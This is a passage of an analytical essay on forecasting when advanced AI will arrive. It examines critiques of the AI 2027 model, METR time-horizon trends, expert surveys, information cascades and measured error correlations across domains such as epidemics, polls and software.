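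In May 2025 Lifland made seven changes to the model, which moved the first method's median 18 months later and the second's 15 months later. Most of the delay came from adopting an assumption in Davidson's takeoff model that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress. This added 13 months to the first method and 8 to the second. Four of the seven changes moved both medians in the same direction. The two methods therefore shared a weakness that was hidden by their original agreement between 2027 and 2028.

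Forecasts by different people using the second method differed more than Lifland's own forecasts from the two methods. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch used the same framework and Lifland's range for RE-Bench, but put the median at 2032 because they thought most of the later gaps would take longer to close. For example, they estimated 18 months for learning to work without ready-made feedback, while Lifland estimated six and Jurkovic three. Their forecast depends on judgment as much as the others do, but it gives a better idea of how uncertain those gaps are than a second method that reuses the first one's inputs.

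Lifland used METR's data but tried to correct for its limits. He thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about six months on real work. Because METR's tasks leave out some of the difficulties of real work, and the people METR timed were not always experts or familiar with the code, he set the requirement at ten years on METR's scale. Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. The size of Lifland's correction was a guess, with an 80% interval running from one month to 1,200 years.

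### The dispute over faster doublings

Both forecasters arrived at 2027 by the first method, which is odd given how far apart their requirements are. Their baseline model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 15-minute horizon. Lifland's requirement of ten working years is about 16 doublings from there, which would take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months per doubling. At the same rate, it would take 45 months, or about 10 doublings, to reach Jurkovic's requirement of a month and a half.

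Much of the difference disappears if progress is "superexponential", meaning that the doublings themselves get faster. In the original simulation's superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This gives 37 months for Lifland's requirement and 29 for Jurkovic's, even before AI starts to speed up the research. The gap between them shrinks from more than two years to eight months. Both forecasters assume a curve on which any number of doublings takes less than 45 months, so their disagreement about how good the AI must be makes little difference to the date.

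In June 2025, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym published a long critique aimed mainly at this curve. He pointed out that it reaches an infinite time horizon on a date that does not depend on today's horizon. Another reader had lowered the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035. The physicist also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecast therefore depended on the forecasters' reasons for choosing one shape over another.

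The forecasters tie the speed of doubling to how capable the AI already is, so they replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond test. They also defended the shape of the curve. METR defines a task's length by how long people take to do it, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. For an AI to reach that level with a finite amount of effective compute, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The forecasters added that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which should carry over from one long task to the next.

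The physicist doubted that it was reasonable to project an infinite horizon. Even if one accepts the argument, it implies only that doublings must speed up eventually, not that they were speeding up in 2025 or by 10% each time. When Lifland later tried to estimate the difficulty of successive doublings, his intuition was that the effect would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and that the formula was too aggressive at shorter ones.

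Another critic, who had also rerun the code, argued that the forecasters had counted one speed-up twice. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but about three and a half months from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Jurkovic cited this recent acceleration as evidence that doublings were getting faster on their own. They separately assumed that AI was already speeding up research. If so, AI assistance could explain the whole acceleration, which would then be no evidence that doublings were also getting faster on their own.

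Lifland replied that the two effects are distinct, since one concerns how hard each doubling is and the other how quickly researchers make progress. That justifies including both in the model, but the critic had objected to using the same few data points to support both. The forecasters later agreed that the recent acceleration, which they had first cited for superexponential growth, was not strong evidence for it, and said they relied more on the conceptual arguments. They also said they should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than their original 45%.

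The physicist found a plainer mistake in how the simulation sped up research. If AI speeds up research 1.1-fold today and 8.5-fold at the milestone, the forecasters meant the speedup halfway there to be 1.87-fold, but the code gave 3.06. They estimated that this error had made the median about nine months too early. They paid each of the two critics $500. With all the corrections and improvements made up to December 2025, Lifland's median by the first method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters also added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

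### Following a correction downstream

Many forecasts now use METR's time horizon series, so a mistake in it would affect all of them. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected its method in "Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results" and cut its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If a forecaster extends the trend at 4.5 months per doubling, the cut delays every later milestone by about six weeks. If the cut affects only the newest models, it also flattens the trend slightly. In January 2026, METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" had put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or roughly eight doublings in two years. Taking a third of a doubling off the end lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days, which adds about two months over another 16 doublings.

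The *AI 2027* forecast and the original AI Futures Model both predate METR's correction. The published *AI 2027* forecast still starts from 15 minutes, and its last dated edits are from December 2025. In April 2026, a few weeks after the correction, the group moved its dates earlier, although the correction alone would have pushed them later. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding systems had improved faster than they expected. Any delay from the correction was small compared with these shifts of about a year and a half.

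This error did little harm because it was a modest change of level in a quantity that was doubling every few months. An error in what the series measures would be more serious. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lifland's horizon of ten working years is 1,250 times longer, or about ten more doublings. Every forecaster who extends the series that far has to assume that the trend continues where METR has no reliable data, and a correction like the one in March can't test that assumption.

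### What a compute slowdown would do to the trend

METR's time-horizon line rose during years when developers' computing power was also growing exponentially. Forecasters who extend the line don't need to estimate spending, chips or algorithms, as the older models do, but their forecasts may still depend on that growth continuing. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how the line would change if the growth slowed.

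Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, as in the compute-based forecasts, and algorithms improve as developers spend computation on experiments. Better algorithms may become harder to find as the field advances, so keeping up a steady rate of improvement takes a growing amount of experimental computation. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, the growth rates are related as follows:

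growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of research computation

Here γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute, and r is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more experimental computation. Slower growth in computation therefore slows both the growth of training runs and the discovery of better algorithms. If γ and r stay constant, halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the time horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

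The historical data fit a constant γ, because both the time horizon and OpenAI's research computation grew at roughly steady rates. Whitfill and colleagues also looked for more direct evidence in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training computation. Across about four orders of magnitude of computation, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in time horizon within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its computation. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means that doubling the time horizon takes four to five times as much effective compute. They don't regard this evidence as decisive, because it comes from only two families, they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the returns seemed to diminish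 somewhat at the top of the range.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its computing budget up to 2030, as reported in the press in September 2025. These imply that the budget will grow more slowly from about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. Reaching an 80% success rate on those tasks would take seven years longer than the trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because AI makes less of the progress they require before the slowdown begins. If returns continue to diminish, as the data weakly suggest, the delays grow, and one-week tasks at a 50% success rate are delayed by seven years instead of two.

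These figures illustrate one spending plan and would change under a different budget. But they show why a time-horizon extrapolation and a compute-based forecast are not independent evidence. If investors lose patience or chip supplies run short, both forecasts will turn out too early. Lifland and Jurkovic partly allowed for this by halving the growth of computation from 2029 in their simulation. A forecaster who just extends METR's line makes an unstated assumption about computing budgets.

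The same framework also gives an estimate of about 3.5-fold a year for algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues note that this closely matches an earlier estimate by researchers at Epoch AI and others. The match offers less support than it seems to, because the new estimate's 95% interval, roughly 2-fold to 37-fold a year, is so wide that almost any earlier estimate would have fallen inside it.

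Whitfill and colleagues disagree with the *AI 2027* forecast mainly over what limits research. In the main version of their model, they assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental computation, so extra researchers, human or artificial, would not speed it up. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more chips. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computation still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But that calculation kept the research staff growing at its past rate of 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, research labour might grow much faster, and the delay could be far shorter.

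## Are expert surveys independent of the models?

Expert surveys provide evidence that is partly independent of compute-based models and the assumptions those models share. A researcher can answer a survey without accepting the scaling hypothesis or extending METR's trend, and she may never have seen a forecasting model. But she reads the same news as the people who build the models and has probably come across some of the dates they predict. The wording of a question can also move her answer by decades. Survey designers did not set out to measure how independent the answers are of the models.

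### Who answers the questions

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It emails researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences and, since the 2023 survey, in one journal. It asks some respondents when they expect the survey's main milestone, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when they expect "full automation of labour", which means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it.

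*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers those of 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, when the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Fielded | Authors invited | Replies (response rate) | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of full automation by |
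|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | Half the authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | The same six venues | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 2098 |

The Forecasting Research Institute recruits its participants, so it has no comparable response rate. Its 2022 tournament brought together 88 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests), 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. Grace and colleagues report its headline figures on risk, in which the superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the AI experts gave 3%.

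The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry, and answers questions every month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the spring 2026 round, in which the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

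Anyone can open an account on Metaculus and forecast, so there is no list of people to sample from. By July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters had answered its question on the first general AI system, and their median was October 2032. To count, a system must pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things, but no one has to show that it can do every job.

These medians range from 2032 to 2050, but a person could expect AI to meet Metaculus's conditions in 2032 and the panel's in 2050 without contradicting themselves.

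### What a larger sample can't fix

Sampling error comes from surveying only some members of a group, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose AI researchers' individual dates for HLMI have a standard deviation of 40 years. The average of 1,714 answers, the number AI Impacts used for its 2023 estimate, would then have a standard error of about one year. This standard error measures how far the sample average might be from the average date among all AI researchers. If the average among all researchers is 20 years too late, surveying every one of them would not correct it.

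Grace and colleagues explain that the confidence interval around their 2023 curve is narrower than the one around the 2022 curve because they surveyed more people, not because respondents' predictions had converged. A reader who mistakes this interval for the uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive will be far too confident.

The wording effect shows how large an error can remain even in a big sample. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet in 2023 the forecast date was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. If the two questions describe the same event, at least one answer is wrong by more than 34 years, whenever the event happens.

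The difference between the two dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in December 2024. The number of respondents rose nearly eightfold between 2016 and 2023. If the difference had been sampling noise, that increase should have cut it to roughly a third, or about 27 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question began with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The respondents who estimated when full automation would happen had first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about an occupation that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Respondents may also have seen a real difference between the milestones, in which case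 less of the gap is error.

A smaller change of wording also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance that it is reached within a given number of years. For HLMI in 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away among people who named years and 34 years away among those who named probabilities. The published figure of 2047 combines the two groups, which separately would have given about 2040 and about 2057.

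The analysts' choices add to this. AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's three answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls, so anyone who uses the final date also relies on those judgements.

Averaging the results from the two wordings is better than reporting only one, but it doesn't remove the error, because nobody knows that the truth lies halfway between them. The gap was much larger in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of some other unlikely events.

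### Whose opinion the survey measures

A large sample can also leave out people who think differently. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in its latest survey, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on. The same problem appeared in 2023, when Grace and colleagues looked up a sample of non-respondents and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

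People inside the companies may have quite different expectations. In a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff know more about unreleased systems, but they have also chosen to work at a company founded on the expectation of rapid progress. It isn't obvious which explains more of the difference.

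Some critics have worried about the opposite bias, that people preoccupied with AI risk are more willing to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives good reasons to think this effect is small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, AI Impacts paid respondents $50, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the matter little or no thought, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

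That convincingly answers the charge that activists drive the results, but only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive. Most respondents can hardly have copied a model they never studied. But without a worked-out view of their own, they may take a date from whatever they last read or heard.

### How surveys and models come to depend on each other

The surveys share questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, gave some respondents the 2016 definition of HLMI. It also asked about a 40-year period to match the 2016 questionnaire. AI Impacts uses 50 years in its other questions of this type, and Grace and colleagues explain that 40 was used in the HLMI question by mistake and kept for consistency. Keeping the wording fixed is right for measuring change, but it means that comparing the surveys cannot reveal an error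 in the wording they share.

Respondents can also see earlier results. AI Impacts' invitations link to its past surveys, and AI Impacts says the 2016 paper was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017. Some researchers have taken the survey more than once. A respondent in 2023 could have looked up the 2022 median before giving a date, although the low share of respondents with a strong interest in the subject suggests that few did.

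Some of the people who run surveys and build models overlap. Grace and colleagues thank Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith, Daniel Kokotajlo and Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla for help with their research. All four worked on models or reports that other forecasters have borrowed from. Their help could not have determined the dates respondents gave, but it could have influenced which milestones the survey covers, and so which dates can be compared.

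Modellers also look at surveys. If a modeller's first run gives 2110 when the latest survey gives 2047, she will probably search her code for a mistake, but she may not search as hard if it gives 2045. Even if each correction she makes is justified, her final answer will tend to agree with the survey because she stopped looking for mistakes once it did. Metaculus forecasters can read both the survey and the model, and modellers and survey respondents can read Metaculus.

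The institute's expert panel shows a more direct connection. In April 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by METR's time horizon. The figure then stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had published for 2019 to 2025. The experts may have reached their forecast in some other way, but anyone who extended METR's older trend would have given the same answer, so an analyst could not count the panel as confirming a model built on METR's data.

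For other questions, panelists had to predict one another's judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them what share of the panel would later choose each of a set of scenarios as the closest match to reality. Its report first presented the answers as ordinary probabilities, and critics objected. According to the correction recorded in the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thought that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario. Such a question is useful when no one can define the outcome exactly. But an expert who thinks her colleagues will misjudge the situation should answer with what she expects them to say, even if she disagrees.

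Language models are an extreme case of dependent respondents. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 3,220 valid answers from hundreds of combinations of language models and reasoning settings, all given the same question word for word from the 2023 survey. The figure in the title is also the researchers' median in the December 2024 survey. Language models learn from text that includes published surveys and the debate about them, so they may be doing little more than repeating what they learned. Their 3,220 answers may hold less independent information than answers from a handful of people who had never seen the surveys.

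### Information cascades

An information cascade can start even when everyone reasons well, once people have seen enough of others' choices to outweigh their own evidence. Suppose AGI will in fact arrive after 2040, and forecasters announce one after another whether they expect it before or after that year. Each has private evidence that is right two-thirds of the time and can see the earlier announcements. Anyone who finds the combined evidence evenly balanced follows her own private evidence.

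1. Ann's evidence happens to point to "before", so she says "before".
2. Ben's evidence also points to "before", and he says so.
3. Carla's evidence points to "after". She can infer from the announcements that Ann and Ben both had evidence for "before", so she counts two against one and says "before".
4. Dev knows that Carla would have said "before" whatever her evidence was, so her announcement tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and also says "before", as does everyone after him.

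A hundred forecasters might now agree because of two misleading pieces of evidence. Carla made the best choice she could, but it hid her evidence from everyone who came later.

With these figures, a cascade settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time. A single forecaster would be wrong a third of the time, and a majority vote of five people who could not see each other's answers would be wrong about 21% of the time. A hundred people agreeing in a cascade are therefore about as reliable as a majority vote of five independent people. If all hundred had voted independently, the majority would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

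AI forecasters publish probabilities and reasons, not just a choice between two options, so a reader can often tell when a forecaster has evidence of her own. This makes a complete cascade, in which forecasters ignore their own evidence and follow earlier forecasts, unlikely. A partial cascade is more plausible. If a forecaster moves her date five years towards the prevailing one and doesn't say so, her readers will take the published date as her own view and move their dates a little further in the same direction.

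### Experiments on social influence

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) reports an experiment on what happens when people see each other's estimates. In groups of twelve, 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds they saw no one else's answers, the group's average, or everyone's individual answers, depending on the condition.

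When the students saw other people's answers, their own became more similar, but the group's estimate didn't become reliably more accurate. In some cases the range of answers narrowed so much that the truth was near its edge or outside it. The students also grew more confident, so anyone judging the groups by their agreement and confidence would have thought they had learned something.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola reached a more favourable conclusion in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online, in groups of 40, to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Each person gave an estimate and then revised it twice. Everyone in the decentralised groups had the same number of connections, while in the centralised groups one person's answers reached all the others. People in a control condition revised their estimates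 without seeing anyone else's answers.

As in Zurich, the answers became more similar. In the decentralised groups, the average also became more accurate, because people with good first estimates tended to revise them less than people with poor ones. In the centralised groups, the average moved towards the central person's answer, which improved accuracy only if that answer was on the same side of the average as the truth.

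AI forecasting looks more like the centralised groups. Thousands of people read METR's time horizons, the Metaculus median and a few well-known scenarios, but the people who produce them read the work of very few of those readers. This improves everyone else's forecasts if the widely read ones are good, but if those share an error, it spreads to people who would otherwise have made different mistakes.

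There is also less reason to expect the helpful effect here, because it depends on accurate people having some sense that they are accurate, as someone who cooks a lot might when estimating calories. No one has had practice at predicting when AGI will arrive, so the people who hold most firmly to their dates may just be the most stubborn.

### Evidence that surveys are partly separate

On some questions, forecasters' answers have not converged, which suggests that they are not all copying the same few sources. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent four months exchanging arguments, with incentives to persuade one another. At the end, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups had access to the same arguments, so something other than shared reading must account for much of their answers. On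 the institute's current panel, disagreement between experts makes up about half of the total variation in their forecasts, which is also evidence against a strong cascade.

The two groups are much closer on dates. In spring 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The superforecasters also gave an earlier median for when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, 2028 against the experts' 2030. The tournament result is therefore good evidence that the two groups judge extinction separately, but forecasters can't assume the same independence on timing.

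Groups that disagree can also err in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a sceptic might check which predictions he chose to score. If he is right, the average of the superforecasters' and experts' predictions would still have been too low, however much the two groups disagreed.

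Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the year's developments about as well as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the result doesn't settle whose long-range dates to trust.

AI Impacts' median date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The Metaculus median also moved eight years earlier between 2023 and 2025. Researchers and Metaculus users may have reacted independently to the same impressive systems, or some may have followed the others' forecasts. We can't tell which from a survey that records only dates.

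### What a survey would have to ask

AI Impacts already asks how much thought respondents have given to the timing of HLMI. To measure dependence, it would also have to ask which forecasts they have read and what dates they remember from them. These questions should come after respondents have given their own dates, so that they aren't reminded of other forecasts before answering. They could then give a second date, chosen as if they had given no weight to other people's conclusions. Many people would find that hard to answer, but a large average difference between the two dates would be informative.

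Surveys could also include questions about the assumptions behind respondents' dates. Respondents might be asked whether present methods would be enough with much more computing power, and what date they would give if they learned that those methods were not enough. If most of the dates became decades later, the survey would share its most important assumption with the compute-based models, even if no respondent had read about one.

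A randomised test would give a firmer number. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings at random, so it could show some respondents Metaculus's 2032 and others the expert panel's 2050 before asking for a date. If the two groups' average answers then differed by six years, a third of the 18-year gap between the forecasts, respondents would be giving the forecast they saw a weight of about one third. At that weight, a published forecast that was 15 years too early would make the average answer five years too early, and inviting more respondents would not reduce the error. The test would not measure any influence from before the survey, so an analyst would also need to show a third group no forecast and ask them what they had already read.

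## How correlated are forecasting errors where outcomes are known?

Researchers have measured how correlated errors are for epidemics, elections, nuclear safety, software and language models' answers, using cases where the truth was known. Most of the average correlations they found were between about 0.4 and 0.9. At those levels, even a large group of sources provides only as much information as one to three independent ones.

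### From a list of errors to an effective number

To measure error correlation, an analyst needs forecasts from several sources on the same resolved questions. She subtracts the outcome from each forecast, then correlates the errors of each pair of sources. Suppose three sources forecast when five building projects will finish. Their errors in weeks, with a plus sign where the forecast date was too late, are as follows.

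| Project | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Each source's errors average zero and their squares add up to 10. To correlate A with B, she multiplies their errors project by project, adds up the products and divides by 10. The products add up to 8, so the correlation is 0.8. C's correlation with each of the others is 0.2.

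Clustering puts sources with similar errors in the same group. A common method starts with each source in its own group and repeatedly joins the two most similar groups. Here it joins A and B first, and the analyst might then look for something they share, such as a builder's schedule.

The mean of the three correlations is 0.4, which gives an effective number of 1.7 for a simple average. The errors in the table confirm this. Each source has a mean squared error of 2, and the average of the three forecasts has a mean squared error of 1.2. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.67.

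She can also get an effective number from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, the table of all pairwise correlations. The calculation splits the errors into uncorrelated patterns, and each eigenvalue is the variance of one pattern. If she rescales each source's errors to a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to 3.

| Eigenvalue | Pattern of error |
|---|---|
| 1.89 | All three miss in the same direction, C by less than half as much as A and B |
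| 0.91 | C misses in one direction, A and B slightly in the other |
| 0.20 | A and B miss in opposite directions |

The error correlation matrix would have three eigenvalues of 1 if the three sources were independent, and one of 3 and two of 0 if they were identical. Dividing the number of sources by the largest eigenvalue therefore gives an effective number of independent sources, which is 1.6 here. This method gives a figure close to the one calculated from the mean correlation when all the sources are about equally correlated.

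Some analysts instead divide the squared number of sources by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which gives 2.0 here. This roughly counts the separate patterns of error, with one for A and B and another for C. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes the average dependence between sources from the number of dimensions in their errors. An analyst who treats the number of dimensions as the number of independent sources will be overconfident. For a hundred sources with pairwise correlations of 0.6, the formula gives 2.7, but their average is only as accurate as the average of 1.7 independent sources.

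Correlation does not reflect any constant error in a source's forecasts. If all three sources had given dates ten weeks later for every project, the correlations would be the same, but the average forecast would be ten weeks too late. The analyst therefore has to check each source's mean error as well.

### Forecasts that draw on the same data

During the pandemic, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected and combined forecasts from dozens of American research teams. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) correlated the errors in one-week-ahead forecasts of new cases from some of the teams' models. The average correlation between pairs of models was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the average within clusters was 0.82, and with four clusters it was 0.91. Not all the teams took part throughout, so the correlations for different pairs cover different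 periods and the clusters are somewhat uncertain.

Dudley and Eisenberg attribute the correlation to similar mathematics and data. Most teams used counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and only a few added other evidence such as wastewater samples or internet searches. Teams also tried to make their own model as accurate as possible, which gave them little reason to make it different from the others.

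The Hub's combined forecast of deaths drew on 28 models and had 34% less error than a baseline that repeated the latest observed figure. If the 28 models had been unbiased with independent errors, and each only 5% better than the baseline, the reduction would have been about 82%. Dudley and Eisenberg put it at 97% because they divided the typical error by 28. Averaging independent errors divides the variance by 28, but divides the typical error only by the square root of 28, about 5.3.

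A correlation of 0.6 could explain most of the remaining gap. The median model had 13% less error than the baseline. If the errors of 28 such models had that correlation, their average would have 32% less error than the baseline, close to the observed 34%. The match is probably partly luck, since the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the 34% from forecasts of deaths. Some of the models were probably biased too.

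The combined forecast was only about 1% more accurate than the best single model, but it had about a quarter less error than the median model. Nobody knew in advance which model would be best, so averaging protected users from relying on a poor one.

Election polls provide many more outcomes. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level American elections. The polls' typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what the usual margins of error implied. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time contained it for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

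The usual margin of error covers only sampling error. To measure the error that polls share, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted a model in which all polls of one election have a common bias and each poll adds its own error. The common bias averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. When they ran the model on simulated polls with no common bias, they got an estimate of only 0.2 points, so the method can't have produced much of the bias found in real polls.

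If the biases follow a bell curve, these figures imply an error correlation of roughly 0.5 between two polls of the same Senate or governor's race, and a little over a third for presidential races. Even an average of many polls of one Senate race would then be little more accurate than an average of two polls with independent errors.

Pollsters tend to miss the same hard-to-reach groups and use similar rules to judge who will vote, so a surprising turnout affects all their polls. It can also affect polls of several races. The polling biases in two races in the same state had correlations of 0.39 to 0.50. In 2016 Donald Trump beat the forecasts of the national vote by only about two points, but state polls erred in the same direction and he won nearly all the swing states.

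Other forecasters can't simply double their own margins of error. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) reports Raphael Nishimura's objection that the factor of two doesn't generalise. Small, carefully designed random samples tend to have less total error than very large non-random samples, even though the small samples have wider stated margins.

A source that works from different information can have much less correlated errors. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) examined estimates of how much work 145 software projects would take. Three statistical models trained on the same project records had error correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 with each other, but only 0.31 to 0.34 with the estimates people had made at the time. The human estimates were also far more accurate. An equal average of all four had nearly twice the error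 of the human estimates alone, so low correlation did not justify giving the models equal weight.

### People who worked separately

In structured expert judgement, an analyst asks specialists about the quantities she needs and some "seed questions" whose answers she knows or will soon learn. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used the seed questions from 28 panels organised by Delft University of Technology to study dependence between experts. For each question, they recorded only whether each expert's median estimate was above or below the true value, then correlated these records.

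A panel of eight experts answered 23 seed questions for a study of how radioactive material disperses. The mean correlation between two experts' errors was 0.55, and pairs ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. The effective number of experts is 1.65 when calculated from the mean correlation and 1.64 when calculated from the largest eigenvalue. On ten questions, all eight experts were too high or all eight were too low. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one question, given how often each expert was too high or too low.

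Ignoring the size of each error usually makes the correlation look weaker. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, a correlation of 0.55 between their signs would correspond to a correlation of about 0.76 between the errors themselves.

Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half the panels, and remarked that many people would have expected stronger evidence of dependence. But they rejected independence in ten of the eleven panels they tested with at least 19 seed questions, and in none of the twelve with 13 or fewer. The experts in those twelve panels may have been just as dependent, but there were too few questions to detect it.

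Experts in one field have often read the same literature, but people can make the same mistake without getting it from a common source. Some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several programmers write the same program separately, then using the majority output. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

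Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults they examined all involved programs from both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked them up from the same teacher.

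Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that different people make the same mistakes on the harder parts. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would not prevent many of the shared failures.

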